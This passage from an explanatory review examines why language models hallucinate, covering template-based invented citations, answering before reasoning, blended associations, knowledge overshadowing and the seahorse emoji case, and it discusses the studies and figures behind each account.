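(The figures come from Yu and colleagues, Yeom and colleagues, and Atabuzzaman and Thomas. For GSM8K, "left to right" means that the model could fill only the 16 positions starting at the leftmost blank.)

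Writing left to right lowered accuracy in the hidden-number task, especially when the answer had to come first. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, where it kept the model from answering before it had reasoned, and slightly reduced the number of objects in image descriptions that weren't in the image. If writing left to right were a major cause of hallucination in general, it should have increased that number.

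Even in the hidden-number task, writing order explains only part of the difference between the models. When they had to answer first, Qwen lost 68% of its accuracy, but LLaDA lost only 26%, even though it was also writing from left to right. Something else about LLaDA must reduce its loss, perhaps its training to predict missing words anywhere in a text. The ability to write in any order isn't enough to prevent such losses. Yu and colleagues found that Dream, which has this ability, lost about 46% of its accuracy on GSM8K when it had to answer first. They suspect that Dream retained some of the behavior of the autoregressive model it came from.

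Answering too early therefore does cause harm, but how much depends on whether the model fixes its answer before it has done the useful computation. An autoregressive model can avoid much of this harm by reasoning first, and a diffusion model can still suffer it even though it can write in any order. More computation also helps models recall some facts, but many factual errors remain. Changing the order helps even less when there is nothing to recall. Qwen accepted 94% of the invented names as real, and Dream, which started from Qwen's weights, accepted 98.5%.

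## Templates: keeping the form when the content is unfamiliar

According to the template account, when a model has nothing to recall but answers anyway, it keeps a familiar form and fills it with material that usually appears in that form.

An academic reference is a clear example of such a form, or template, with slots for the authors, year, title and journal in much the same order every time. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model replied with a reference to a paper that does not exist:

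| Slot | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Is it real? |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora | At least the first two names come from a real study |
| Year | 2010 | Invented |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | Only the part before the colon comes from a real title |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | The journal exists |
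| Volume and pages | 12(1), 1–10 | Invented |

Each slot contains the right kind of thing, so nothing looks wrong until someone searches for the paper.

### From a familiar form to a false answer

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *GhostCite* that references follow "rigid syntactic templates", which a model can easily imitate by combining names, venues and terms that are common in a field, such as the surname Vaswani and the conference NeurIPS. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) applies the same idea to other requests that call for more detail than the training data can support, such as a biography of an obscure person.

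The argument has four steps:

1. Models learn forms more reliably than particular contents. Every reference in the training text is another example of the form, but most papers appear in only a few of them.
2. An unfamiliar question still matches some form. A request for papers on a topic that nobody has studied looks much like a request for papers on a popular one.
3. The form requires content. After "Journal of", nearly every text continues with the name of a subject.
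4. The most typical content fills the slot. The blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives the example of a sentence about "my friend Mr.", where the best guess at the next word is Smith, the most common surname.

The third step overlaps with the early commitment account, because the model must already have begun the form. But timing matters less here, since extra time to think doesn't supply missing content. The argument also doesn't explain why the model fills the slot instead of abstaining. That requires another explanation, such as the weak abstention signals that Nguyen and colleagues describe.

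In a statement reproduced in the forum post *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet, who created the Keras software library, argues that models mostly retrieve "program templates", such as the procedure for solving ax + b = c, and apply them to new values. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, gives an example of how this goes wrong. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. That is the right answer to a well-known trick question in which both weights are one kilo, but this prompt gave two different weights.

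### Which parts of a reference are real

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in any of the four databases searched. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Fifty of the removed references were themselves fabricated, which made the task harder because some passages may have had no suitable paper.

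When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it usually got the journal (97.1%) and year (95.8%) right, but it got the authors right only 51.7% of the time. When the authors were wrong, typically the first was correct and the coauthors were invented. Topaz and colleagues accepted "et al." in place of the remaining names, so a model could have stopped after the first author without losing credit, although the prompt asked for a complete reference.

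Two models can also name real papers equally often but differ in how much of each reference they get right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both named a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time. Opus gave the correct authors for 78.7% of those papers, and Sonnet for only 28.7%. This supports the first step of the argument, since Sonnet could write an author list of the right kind for many papers even when it got the names wrong.

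In the main part of the GPT-4.1 study, Niimi asked the model for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 named a real paper but had errors, and 17 matched no paper. Niimi told the model to leave a field empty if it was unsure, so the form did not strictly require it to guess.

The title and first-author slots became steadily more accurate as a paper's citation count rose. The coauthor and journal slots were almost always wrong for less-cited papers and improved only at around 1,000 citations. Niimi attributes this difference to people mentioning titles and first authors in many kinds of text, but giving the other details almost only in reference lists.

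The year showed no relationship with citations, and Niimi infers that the model guesses it from when research on the topic was most active. That is hard to reconcile with the 95.8% that Topaz and colleagues found. Niimi's prompt may explain the difference, since it specified recent papers and its sample record had 2023 in the year field. In all four of the faulty references that Niimi examines in detail, the model wrote 2023 instead of an earlier year.

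Niimi also measured how closely each reference to a real paper matched the correct version. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). A fitted curve passed its midpoint at about 90 citations, and Niimi reports that papers with more than 1,248 were reproduced almost word for word. Neither number is a firm threshold. The midpoint depends on the best and worst references in a small sample, and three of the four faulty references concern papers with more than 3,000 citations. The correlation is strong but covers only real papers. An invented paper has no citation count, so the study can't show whether models invent more papers when the subject is obscure.

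Some newer models also start the template more often. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared successive models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on research-level mathematics, without internet access. The 2026 models cited far more references than their predecessors, so a typical response contained more invented ones. The share of fake references rose from 10.2% to 20.1% for DeepSeek but fell from 22.2% to 14.7% for the largest Qwen models. The paper conjectures that the models would normally look up the sources they cite, and that without a search tool they keep citing but invent the sources. If so, training a model to use sources can make it hallucinate more when it has no access to them.

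### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Ordinary sentences have forms too. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, study syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, past participle. If a pattern t is much more common in texts about a subject d than in the data as a whole, a model may treat the pattern as a sign of the subject:

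P(t | d) ≫ P(t)

To test this, the researchers trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 sentences that linked pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern. They then asked the models to complete the pairs after changing the words, the pattern or both. These are the results for the 13B instruction-tuned model:

| Change to the wording | Correct, with the subject's own pattern | Correct, with another subject's pattern |
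|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The model gave the trained answer just as often when key words were replaced by their opposites, as in "Where is Paris undefined?" Its answer seems to have depended on the name and the sentence pattern, and little on the change in meaning. Random words usually prevented the trained answer, though one model did answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

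With a pattern from another subject, the model often failed to complete a pair that it had completed correctly before. Shaib and colleagues had deliberately made the wording neutral, so the pattern was the best available clue to which kind of fact the sentence needed. In one of their sentences, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, wording that could just as well introduce a capital or a continent. The failures therefore do not necessarily show that the model can recall a fact only in the right form. The experiment shows that models can learn to answer from a pattern, but it is weaker evidence that they do so when the words make clear what the question is about.

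### Familiar concepts in scrambled text

The second step of the argument is that unfamiliar input still matches some familiar form. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) looked for this inside small models in *From Noise to Narrative*. Like Ferrando and colleagues, they used sparse autoencoders to break hidden states into features. They then shuffled texts and counted how many features became active in Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters.

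Scrambled text activated more meaningful features than intact text. When Suresh and colleagues shuffled single words, an average of 81 extra features became active in layer 9. Shuffling longer blocks, which preserves more of the text's structure, had a smaller effect. They conclude that the model imposes familiar concepts on input that lacks a clear meaning. Another possibility is that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text needs more features to approximate an unusual hidden state.

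They also fed random noise to an image model and found features that responded to particular kinds of object in real photographs. Adding some of these features to the model's hidden states made it label other images as those objects. They did not repeat this test with a language model.

To connect features with hallucination, the researchers had Gemma 2B summarise 1,006 articles. They used the features active while the model processed each article to predict whether its summary would be more or less faithful than the median, and were right 73% of the time. Suppressing ten features lowered the average hallucination score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score might have fallen somewhat after any change to the model, because the researchers had picked those summaries for their high scores. The articles were ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't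 show that scrambled or unfamiliar input causes hallucination.

World models, which predict how a scene will change after an action, provide a clearer example of a familiar form replacing an unfamiliar one. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how such a model can reconstruct a new maze with the player and goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from its training data.

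### When a list runs out of facts

Some prompts call for more items than exist. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (*From Loops to Oops*, 2024) gave models from the Pythia, OLMo and Llama families the start of a numbered list, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The rings have five colours, so a model that keeps to the format has to fill the other 20 lines with something else.

The researchers used 95 questions of this kind and labelled every item as correct, invented or a repeat. The models nearly always began with correct items, then invented others and finally repeated themselves. In biographies, the change was gradual. The text first reused the same sentence patterns with small changes, which the researchers call degenerate text, and later repeated whole passages word for word.

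The models kept the list format at every stage. Stronger models invented items where weaker ones repeated them, possibly because inventing a colour, unlike repeating one, requires new content of the right type. This shift appeared with more parameters, more pretraining and instruction tuning. When the list was about someone who does not exist, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura, the share of invented items rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

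Asking for 25 items encouraged this, but it wasn't the only cause. With no number in the prompt, larger Pythia models still produced an average of 6.2 invented items, compared with 2.9 for smaller ones. Raising the temperature reduced repetition but increased invention. These models are old, and many had no instruction tuning, so they were unlikely to stop a list early. When shown a few lists that ended, the Llama base models often changed the subject instead of inventing more items. The order in which the failures appeared is therefore more informative about current models than their frequency.

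Ivgi and colleagues describe all three failures as fallbacks that models use when they lack knowledge. This differs slightly from being out of distribution. The Olympic rings are a familiar subject, but a model listing their colours can still run out because there are no more to name.

### Unfamiliar by what measure?

A prompt is out of distribution if it differs from the model's training data in a respect that must be specified. Almost any long prompt is new as an exact string of words, so a study needs a narrower measure of unfamiliarity, and researchers have to choose it before they look at the errors. Otherwise they can explain every error by calling the question unfamiliar, and every success by supposing that the training data contained something similar.

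*Future of AI* asserts that models are "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in the training data, and that familiarity, not complexity, determines whether they succeed. But it gives no way to tell in advance whether a problem has an equivalent. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a similar argument in a March 2026 podcast, quoted in the forum post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*. He argued that models can pretend to be intelligent within a certain region and look stupid outside it. We can't use this to predict errors without knowing where the region ends.

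Shaib and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested models they had not trained. They classed a prompt pattern as the task's own if the model answered correctly with it and as foreign if the model answered incorrectly. They then replaced some words with synonyms. When classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, GPT-4o scored 69% with the task's own patterns and 36% with foreign ones. A prompt that fails once, for whatever reason, will often fail again after a small change in wording, so the sorting alone could produce much of this gap. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that the model had been trained on these prompts.

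McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, avoided this circularity. They reasoned that a model trained to predict internet text should do better on common tasks and on tasks whose answers are probable pieces of text, even if there is a fixed rule for finding the answer. They then compared common and rare versions of the same task. These are some of their results for GPT-4:

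| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common version | Accuracy, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a simple cipher | The probability of the right answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The probability of the right answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding in a simple cipher | The probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence by shifting each letter back through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, it correctly wrote "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent and has a similar opening, but the coded text contains no reference to an apocalypse.

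Missing knowledge of the world can't explain these errors, because the prompt determined the right answer. The difficulty of the rule can't explain them either, since shifting by 12 is no more complicated than shifting by 13. The template account predicts this kind of error, a fluent guess in place of a calculation. But the models are from 2023, and a reasoning model that decodes one letter at a time may not make the same mistake.

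Other measures of unfamiliarity are also available before a test, such as how often people cite a paper or how thoroughly a researcher has shuffled a text, but they don't all measure the same kind. A question about Haru Tanemura's manga has familiar wording and an unfamiliar name, while a shuffled article has familiar words in an unfamiliar order. A model could handle one well and the other badly, so evidence about one kind of unfamiliarity may not apply to another.

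### Do new proofs refute the account?

In 2026, AI models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. These new proofs cannot have been in the training data, so models do more than retrieve complete answers, and it is hard to maintain that they are helpless with new problems. Some of Chollet's more specific claims are also outdated. He said models were about 70% accurate at adding unfamiliar numbers, but GPT-5 was far more reliable than that in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues.

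One reply is that Chollet made an exception for models that run inside a search process. A reasoning model arguably conducts such a search when it tries an approach, finds a mistake and tries another, especially if a program checks its proofs. On this view, the proofs count against his claim only if the models produced them without such a search.

Another reply is that even a new proof combines known techniques. That is probably true of many proofs, including those by people. But if every new arrangement of familiar parts counts as recombination, no proof could be evidence against the claim that models only recombine, and the claim has very little content.

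The template account of hallucination needs only a weaker claim than that one, that a model without the right content tends to use typical content instead. A model can derive a theorem from axioms by reasoning, but it can't work out who wrote a particular paper in 2010 that way. Checking a reference also requires a database or a library, whereas a proof can be checked step by step. The same model could therefore find a correct proof and cite an invented paper when introducing it. The models in *ResearchMath-14K* similarly invented references in their answers to mathematical questions.

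### Typical, rare and similar

If the template account is right, false answers should have a typical form. Invented references mostly do, though they imitate real ones imperfectly. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models in four academic fields and checked them against three databases. References that failed the check had slightly fewer authors than those that passed, and only 5% contained "et al.", compared with 22%. A classifier using only the references' text separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.876.

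That figure may partly reflect how Naser sorted the references. The check depended partly on whether the authors and year matched, and 58.3% of the "hallucinated" group were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold. Counting those as real lowers the overall hallucination rate from about 42% to 17%. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognise inaccurate references to real papers.

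The account also predicts more errors about rare content. All ten models hallucinated more when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work (74.1% on average) than for "seminal and foundational" work (55.0%). Both rates are above the overall 42%, presumably because the comparison covers only some of the prompts. The rate also varied by field, from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, which probably has less text online. Other accounts predict this too, though, because a model is less likely to have stored a rare fact.

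Finally, errors should be similar across models, since different models learn much the same forms. Naser's classifier still averaged an AUROC of 0.834 when trained on nine models and tested on the tenth. But different models rarely invent the same paper. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% were real, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models produced. The inventions in the biomedical study also bore little resemblance to those already in print for the same passages.

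Disagreement between models is weaker evidence against this account than it seems, because models can share a template and its likely fillers yet rarely produce the same reference. If a reference has four slots, each with ten equally likely fillers, two models choosing independently will agree on any given slot one time in ten, but on the whole reference only one time in 10,000. The three false titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation fit this pattern, since they all differ but draw on similar machine learning topics and well-known universities. A better test would compare models slot by slot, to see whether they favour the same surnames, years and journals, and whether these are the most common ones in the field.

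Another test could separate the effect of the form from that of missing knowledge. Researchers could choose papers that a model can't identify even with hints, then ask about them in forms that call for different amounts of detail. One prompt might ask for any information about the paper, and another might give the first half of a reference to complete. The model's knowledge would be the same in both cases, so if the template account is right, it should invent more details when the form has more slots to fill, even if both prompts allow "I don't know" as an answer.

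## Blending: familiar associations that combine into a false answer

The template account applies when a model lacks the right content. But a model can also give a false answer to an ordinary question even when the right answer was in its training text. Each part of a prompt makes the words that usually appear with it more likely, and together the parts can favour an answer that breaks one of the prompt's conditions.

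*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model completing a name that starts with "El" in a text about a successful singer born in New York. "Elvis Crespo" would be correct. The model wrote "Elton John", who is much more famous but comes from England. When the researchers added that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, "Elton John" became even more likely, because he wrote songs for that film.

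### How associations add up

Sun and colleagues describe these effects with subsequences. A subsequence is what remains of a text after you delete any number of tokens and keep the rest in order, so "singer New York" is a subsequence of "the singer was born in New York". The association between a subsequence s in the prompt and a phrase o in the output is

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o is in the output | s is in the prompt) / P(o is in the output) ]

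If a phrase appears in 1% of all outputs but in 8% of outputs when the prompt contains s, the ratio is 8 and Ψ is ln 8, or about 2.08. A value of zero means that s makes no difference. If the subsequences act independently, their associations simply add up:

log P(o | prompt) = log P(o) + the sum of Ψ(o, s) over every subsequence s in the prompt

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios. Suppose that the two singers' names are equally common overall and that the parts of the text change their probabilities by these invented factors:

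| Part of the text | "Elton John" | "Elvis Crespo" |
|---|---|---|
| "successful singer" and "El" | × 8 | × 2 |
| "born in New York" | × 1 | × 3 |
| Both parts together | × 8 | × 6 |
| Both parts and "Lion King" | × 40 | × 6 |

The birthplace favours Crespo, but too weakly to prevent the false answer. This error doesn't require any training text to state that Elton John was born in New York.

The independence assumption can't be strictly true, because "New York" and "York" are both subsequences and overlap. The sum can also produce probabilities above 100%. If a phrase has a probability of 5% and two triggers each raise it tenfold, the formula gives 500%. Sun and colleagues offer this part of their argument as an intuition rather than a proof.

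They distinguish two kinds of error. In the first, the false answer has a much stronger association than the true one, so the model is confidently wrong. In the second, the associations are about equal and the model picks one answer by chance. The second kind includes questions about very rare facts, where nothing in the prompt is strongly associated with any answer. They also use the scheme to explain snowballing, since a wrong answer already in the text adds associations of its own, and they claim to unify 15 known causes of hallucination. A scheme this broad could explain almost any error afterwards, because most wrong answers have some connection with the prompt. It becomes more useful if researchers can identify the words responsible and predict their other effects.

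### Finding the words that trigger an error

To find the trigger for a hallucination, Sun and colleagues make 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others that the model represents similarly. "Born" might become "died" or "founded", and "before" might become "after". They run the model on every variant and record whether the false phrase still appears. They then start with single tokens, keep the 20 most strongly associated with the false phrase, and try adding one more token to each. They repeat this until they have found the best subsequence of each length.

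They then tested whether the triggers also work in other contexts. They kept half of each prompt's tokens, filled the gaps in four ways, from random tokens to sentences by ChatGPT, and measured how often the same false phrase came back. For comparison, they chose the tokens with several standard methods for estimating which words matter most in a prompt. These are some of the results for a 70B Llama model:

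| Kind of question | False phrase returns, with the new method's tokens | With the best other method's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 29.0% | 4.9% |
| US senators | 42.9% | 11.1% |
| Prime numbers | 70.4% | 39.3% |
| Numerical questions | 86.8% | 58.4% |

Across all seven kinds of question, the new method averaged 46.5% and the best other method averaged 19.8%. For the smaller model Olmo-7B, the averages were 42.5% and 27.5%.

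The comparison favors the new method, which searches for tokens that work across many variants of a prompt, while the others look for tokens that matter in one prompt. The rates themselves are more informative than the comparison, though some false phrases may return easily whatever the prompt contains. On the numerical questions, for example, even the weakest of the other methods reproduced the false phrase 54.4% of the time. The biographies are better evidence, since the other methods' tokens rarely reproduced the error.

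In one example, GPT-4o was asked to summarize a research paper at a given web address. It instead described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous 2014 paper with a different address. The search traced the error to fragments of the address. GPT-4o also named the Adam paper when a similar address followed a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, and when nearly everything else in the prompt was random text in several languages.

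Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could also check whether the triggers and false phrases occur together there. They searched about 400 million documents and calculated how often a document containing the trigger also contained the false phrase. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error. That fits the theory, but unlike Ψ, neither measure adjusts for how common the phrase is in general, so a very common phrase would score high on both even if it had no special connection with the trigger.

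Sun and colleagues also explain why a model might favor common associations over rare ones. For a simplified transformer, they derive an upper limit on how strongly training adjusts an association. The limit is proportional to the trigger's frequency times the gap between the model's prediction and the true frequency of the next token. If one trigger is a thousand times rarer than another and the gap is the same, its limit is a thousand times lower. The model could therefore learn the usual association for "machine learning researcher" well but learn little about a rare exception.

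### When one condition overshadows another

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, study prompts that set two conditions. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the snowballing experiment.) They say that condition A overshadows condition B if adding B makes almost no difference to the answer y:

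P(y | A, B) ≈ P(y | A)

When asked to list outstanding female AI scientists, Olmo-7B included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. It also named Albert Einstein when asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity.

They compared these errors with counts from the training text. For AI scientists, they found 431 mentions of men and none of women, so that error may come from missing knowledge rather than competition between two things the model had learned. For the relativity question, they found 11,365 affirmative statements and 7,265 negative ones. The ratio is only about 1.6 to 1, so frequency alone probably doesn't explain why "not" had so little effect.

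Zhang and colleagues found clearer evidence by training existing models on invented facts, in which many examples shared one answer and a few had another. Their follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), includes a set about places. Five training examples describe different events and give "Dubai" as the location, while a sixth gives "Istanbul". All six contain the same question about where the event took place. If the question overshadows the event, the model will answer "Dubai" for all six.

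The relative hallucination rate, R, measures this by dividing how often a model gives the common answer when that answer is wrong by how often it gives the common answer when that answer is right. If a model answers "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul events, R is 45/90, or 50%.

In the 2024 experiments, R rose with the imbalance in every task. When the common answer had ten times as many examples as the rare one, R for Llama 2 7B ranged from 45.7% on questions about dates to 72.7% on questions containing "not". At a hundred to one, it ranged from 68.2% to 83.0% across the four tasks. Raising weight decay, a training setting that normally helps a model generalise, also made these errors more common. Zhang and colleagues therefore interpret overshadowing as overgeneralisation, in which the model applies the common pattern to its exceptions.

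The models made these errors on facts they had seen in training, and every training statement was true within the invented world. Blending can therefore occur without unfamiliar input or errors in the training text. Rarity alone cannot explain the rise in errors on the 2025 sets of invented facts, because the rare answer always had exactly one example and only the number of examples of the common answer changed.

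### The log-linear law

For the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues also trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which let them control the data exactly. They varied three quantities:

- Relative popularity, P: the number of examples of the common fact divided by the number of examples of the rare one.
- Relative length, L: the combined length of the shared wording and the distinguishing words, divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone.
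- Model size, S: the number of parameters.

They report that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The other six symbols are constants estimated from the data. P_c is the popularity ratio at which the predicted rate reaches zero, and α determines how fast the rate rises from there.

To see how the first law works, take α = 0.1 and P_c = 0.06, with natural logarithms. These illustrative values roughly fit the 2024 results for Llama 2 7B on questions about places:

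| Common examples per rare example | Rate under the law | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51.2% |
| 25 | 60% | 59.4% |
| 50 | 67% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 74% | 74.4% |

With these constants, each doubling of P adds about 7 percentage points to the rate. The law would give a rate of 28% for two equally popular facts and more than 100% once the ratio passed about 1,300 to 1, so it can hold only over a limited range.

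A formula with two constants can easily fit four points, and some of the 2024 results fit much less well. On random tokens, the rate for Pythia-1B rose from 38.9% at ten to one to 80.3% at 25 to one, then levelled off near 100%. The constants must also vary between tasks, since Llama's rates at the same ratio were very different for dates and for questions containing "not".

As a stronger test of the law, Zhang and colleagues used the curves from random tokens to predict R for models that they then trained on natural-language facts. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the measured rate, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate was 50%. But the researchers built both kinds of dataset to the same design, with known ratios. In ordinary training text, one fact can appear in many wordings and compete with many other facts, and they acknowledge that measuring its popularity accurately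 is an unsolved problem.

The law for length implies that a single decisive word has less effect in a longer prompt. One model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". Zhang and colleagues count one distinguishing token in this prompt, "singer", and six shared ones, so L is 7. If β were 0.1, quadrupling L to 28 would add about 14 percentage points to the hallucination rate.

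They give a similar example in which GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive. When a longer prompt listed the contents of the box, starting with a dead cat and a radioactive item, the model answered 50%, as in the original thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive. The longer prompt also resembles the usual telling more closely, so its length may not have caused the error. The experiments with random tokens avoid this problem.

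The law for model size has the weakest support. In the 2024 tests on random tokens, the average rate rose only from 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model to 82.1% for the largest, which has about 17 times as many parameters. At a ratio of a hundred to one, the smallest model's rate was higher than the largest's, at 95.8% against 92.7%. Llama 2 7B averaged 90.3%, but it differs from the Pythia models in more than size.

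### Is the overshadowed answer still there?

A model that answers "Dubai" for the Istanbul event may never have learned the exception, or it may have learned it and failed to use it. A decoding method from the 2025 paper helps to separate the two. It removes one word at a time from the prompt X to make a shortened prompt, X′, and looks for a word whose removal leaves the model's predictions largely unchanged. It then scores each plausible next token y by how much the removed word raises its probability:

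score(y) = log P(y | X) − log P(y | X′)

Suppose someone asks a model for a famous African researcher in machine learning. Using invented numbers, say the model gives Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, a probability of 0.30 and a correct name 0.06. Without the word "African", the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.005. Greedy decoding would start writing "Yoshua Bengio", but the method picks the correct name because the word "African" makes it 12 times as probable and makes Bengio slightly less probable.

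For Llama 2 7B, this raised accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% on the invented facts about dates, and from 20.8% to 46.8% on random tokens. Many of the rare answers therefore still affected the model's probabilities, even though the model had given common answers instead. Prompting the model to reason step by step gave 40.4% accuracy on the dates, no better than greedy decoding. This counts against early commitment as the explanation for these errors, since the extra computation should have helped if early commitment were the cause.

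The method made much less difference on ordinary questions. Accuracy rose from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA and fell from 42.7% to 41.2% on the MMLU exam questions. Either overshadowing causes few of the errors on those tests, or the method creates about as many errors as it corrects.

### The seahorse emoji

The seahorse emoji is a harder case because several explanations seem to apply at once. Unicode, the standard that determines which emojis phones and computers share, has no seahorse emoji. According to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026), the Unicode Consortium declined the last serious proposal for one in 2018. Yet many people are sure they remember it, often as a small, left-facing seahorse with a curled tail.

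In 2025, several chatbots also claimed that it existed. When Futurism asked Claude Sonnet 4, it answered yes and wrote a unicorn. It then corrected itself with a wave, said that this was wrong too, and ended by saying that the seahorse was definitely in the standard set. One user's ChatGPT went through hundreds of emojis. But Google's AI Mode gave Futurism a correct answer, and in a side-by-side test published by Artificial Analysis, one model replied that no seahorse existed and suggested combining a horse with a wave.

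Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher, investigated the failure with the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Normally, a model multiplies the hidden state from its top layer by a large matrix to get a score for every token. *The logit lens* explains that a researcher can apply the same matrix to the hidden state from any lower layer to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there.

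Vogel's analysis indicates that the model combines the concepts of "seahorse" and "emoji" before it writes anything. The same process works for a fish emoji because "fish" and "emoji" combine to match a real output. According to an explanation reproduced in the blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the output matrix then compares the hidden state with the vector for each available token. There is no token for a seahorse emoji, so a different one gets the highest score.

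A toy version with three components shows why the results look like near misses. Suppose the hidden state has a value of 1 for sea life, 1 for horse and 1 for emoji. The score of a token is the sum of the products, component by component:

| Possible output | Sea life | Horse | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji (not available) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
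| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The word "horse" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The horse and the fish score equally, and higher than any other real option. Actual vectors have thousands of components, and some emojis take several tokens, but the principle is the same. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model can identify it as a horse or a unicorn, which explains why it then corrects itself.

The logit lens can mislead because a lower layer may store information in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode correctly. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* also warns that a lens can score well just by predicting common tokens such as commas. That probably doesn't explain "seahorse", which is an uncommon word. But like a probe, the lens can't show that the combined state causes the wrong emoji, which would require activation patching. Outside researchers can't apply either method to models like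 GPT-5, whose weights are not public.

### Commitment, blending or false memory

Early commitment explains why a false "yes" leads to a wrong emoji, since almost every text that begins "Yes, the seahorse emoji is" continues with an emoji. It doesn't explain why "yes" was so probable, and delaying the answer doesn't always help. In one run recorded by SeahorseBench, a small test site set up in September 2025, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b decided on "yes" in its private reasoning and then repeatedly tried the dolphin emoji there. The corrections also differ from GPT-4's snowballing on prime numbers. These models rejected each wrong emoji instead of defending it, though they often still claimed that a right one existed.

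Blending explains why the wrong emojis tend to be horses, unicorns and sea animals. It may also explain the "yes", because "emoji" is associated with many sea animals and a seahorse would fit among them. Vogel, quoted in *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, suggests that people and models may have made this generalisation independently, or that the models may have learned the claim from people who believed it. In the second case, the "yes" would repeat a popular myth from the training text, and only the wrong emoji would be an example of blending.

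People's memories of a seahorse emoji probably don't come from a real emoji, although a similar symbol once existed. In *Long time no sea* (2026), Matt Sephton reports finding a seahorse among the built-in symbols of a 1988 Toshiba word processor. It takes the dragon's place in a row of zodiac animals, and the Japanese word for seahorse means "the dragon's lost child". Emojipedia considers it unlikely that many people who remember the emoji used this machine.

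Researchers could separate these explanations by taking a model's public training text, removing every claim that the emoji exists, and retraining a small model on the rest. If it still answered "yes", copied false memories could not be the cause. They could also ask about other sea animals that have no emoji and for which nobody claims to remember one. Blending predicts false answers for these too, while false memories predict mostly correct ones. To test early commitment, they could compare how often a model claims that the emoji exists when it answers immediately and when it first lists the sea animals that have emojis.

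Newer models do better when asked simply whether a seahorse emoji exists. Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro, and all five chose "no" over "yes" and "maybe". Some of this improvement may come from publicity. Sonar Pro cited web pages about the false memory, including one about models that answer "yes", and models trained since 2025 may have learned from similar pages. The result doesn't show that newer models have stopped making this kind of error in less famous cases.

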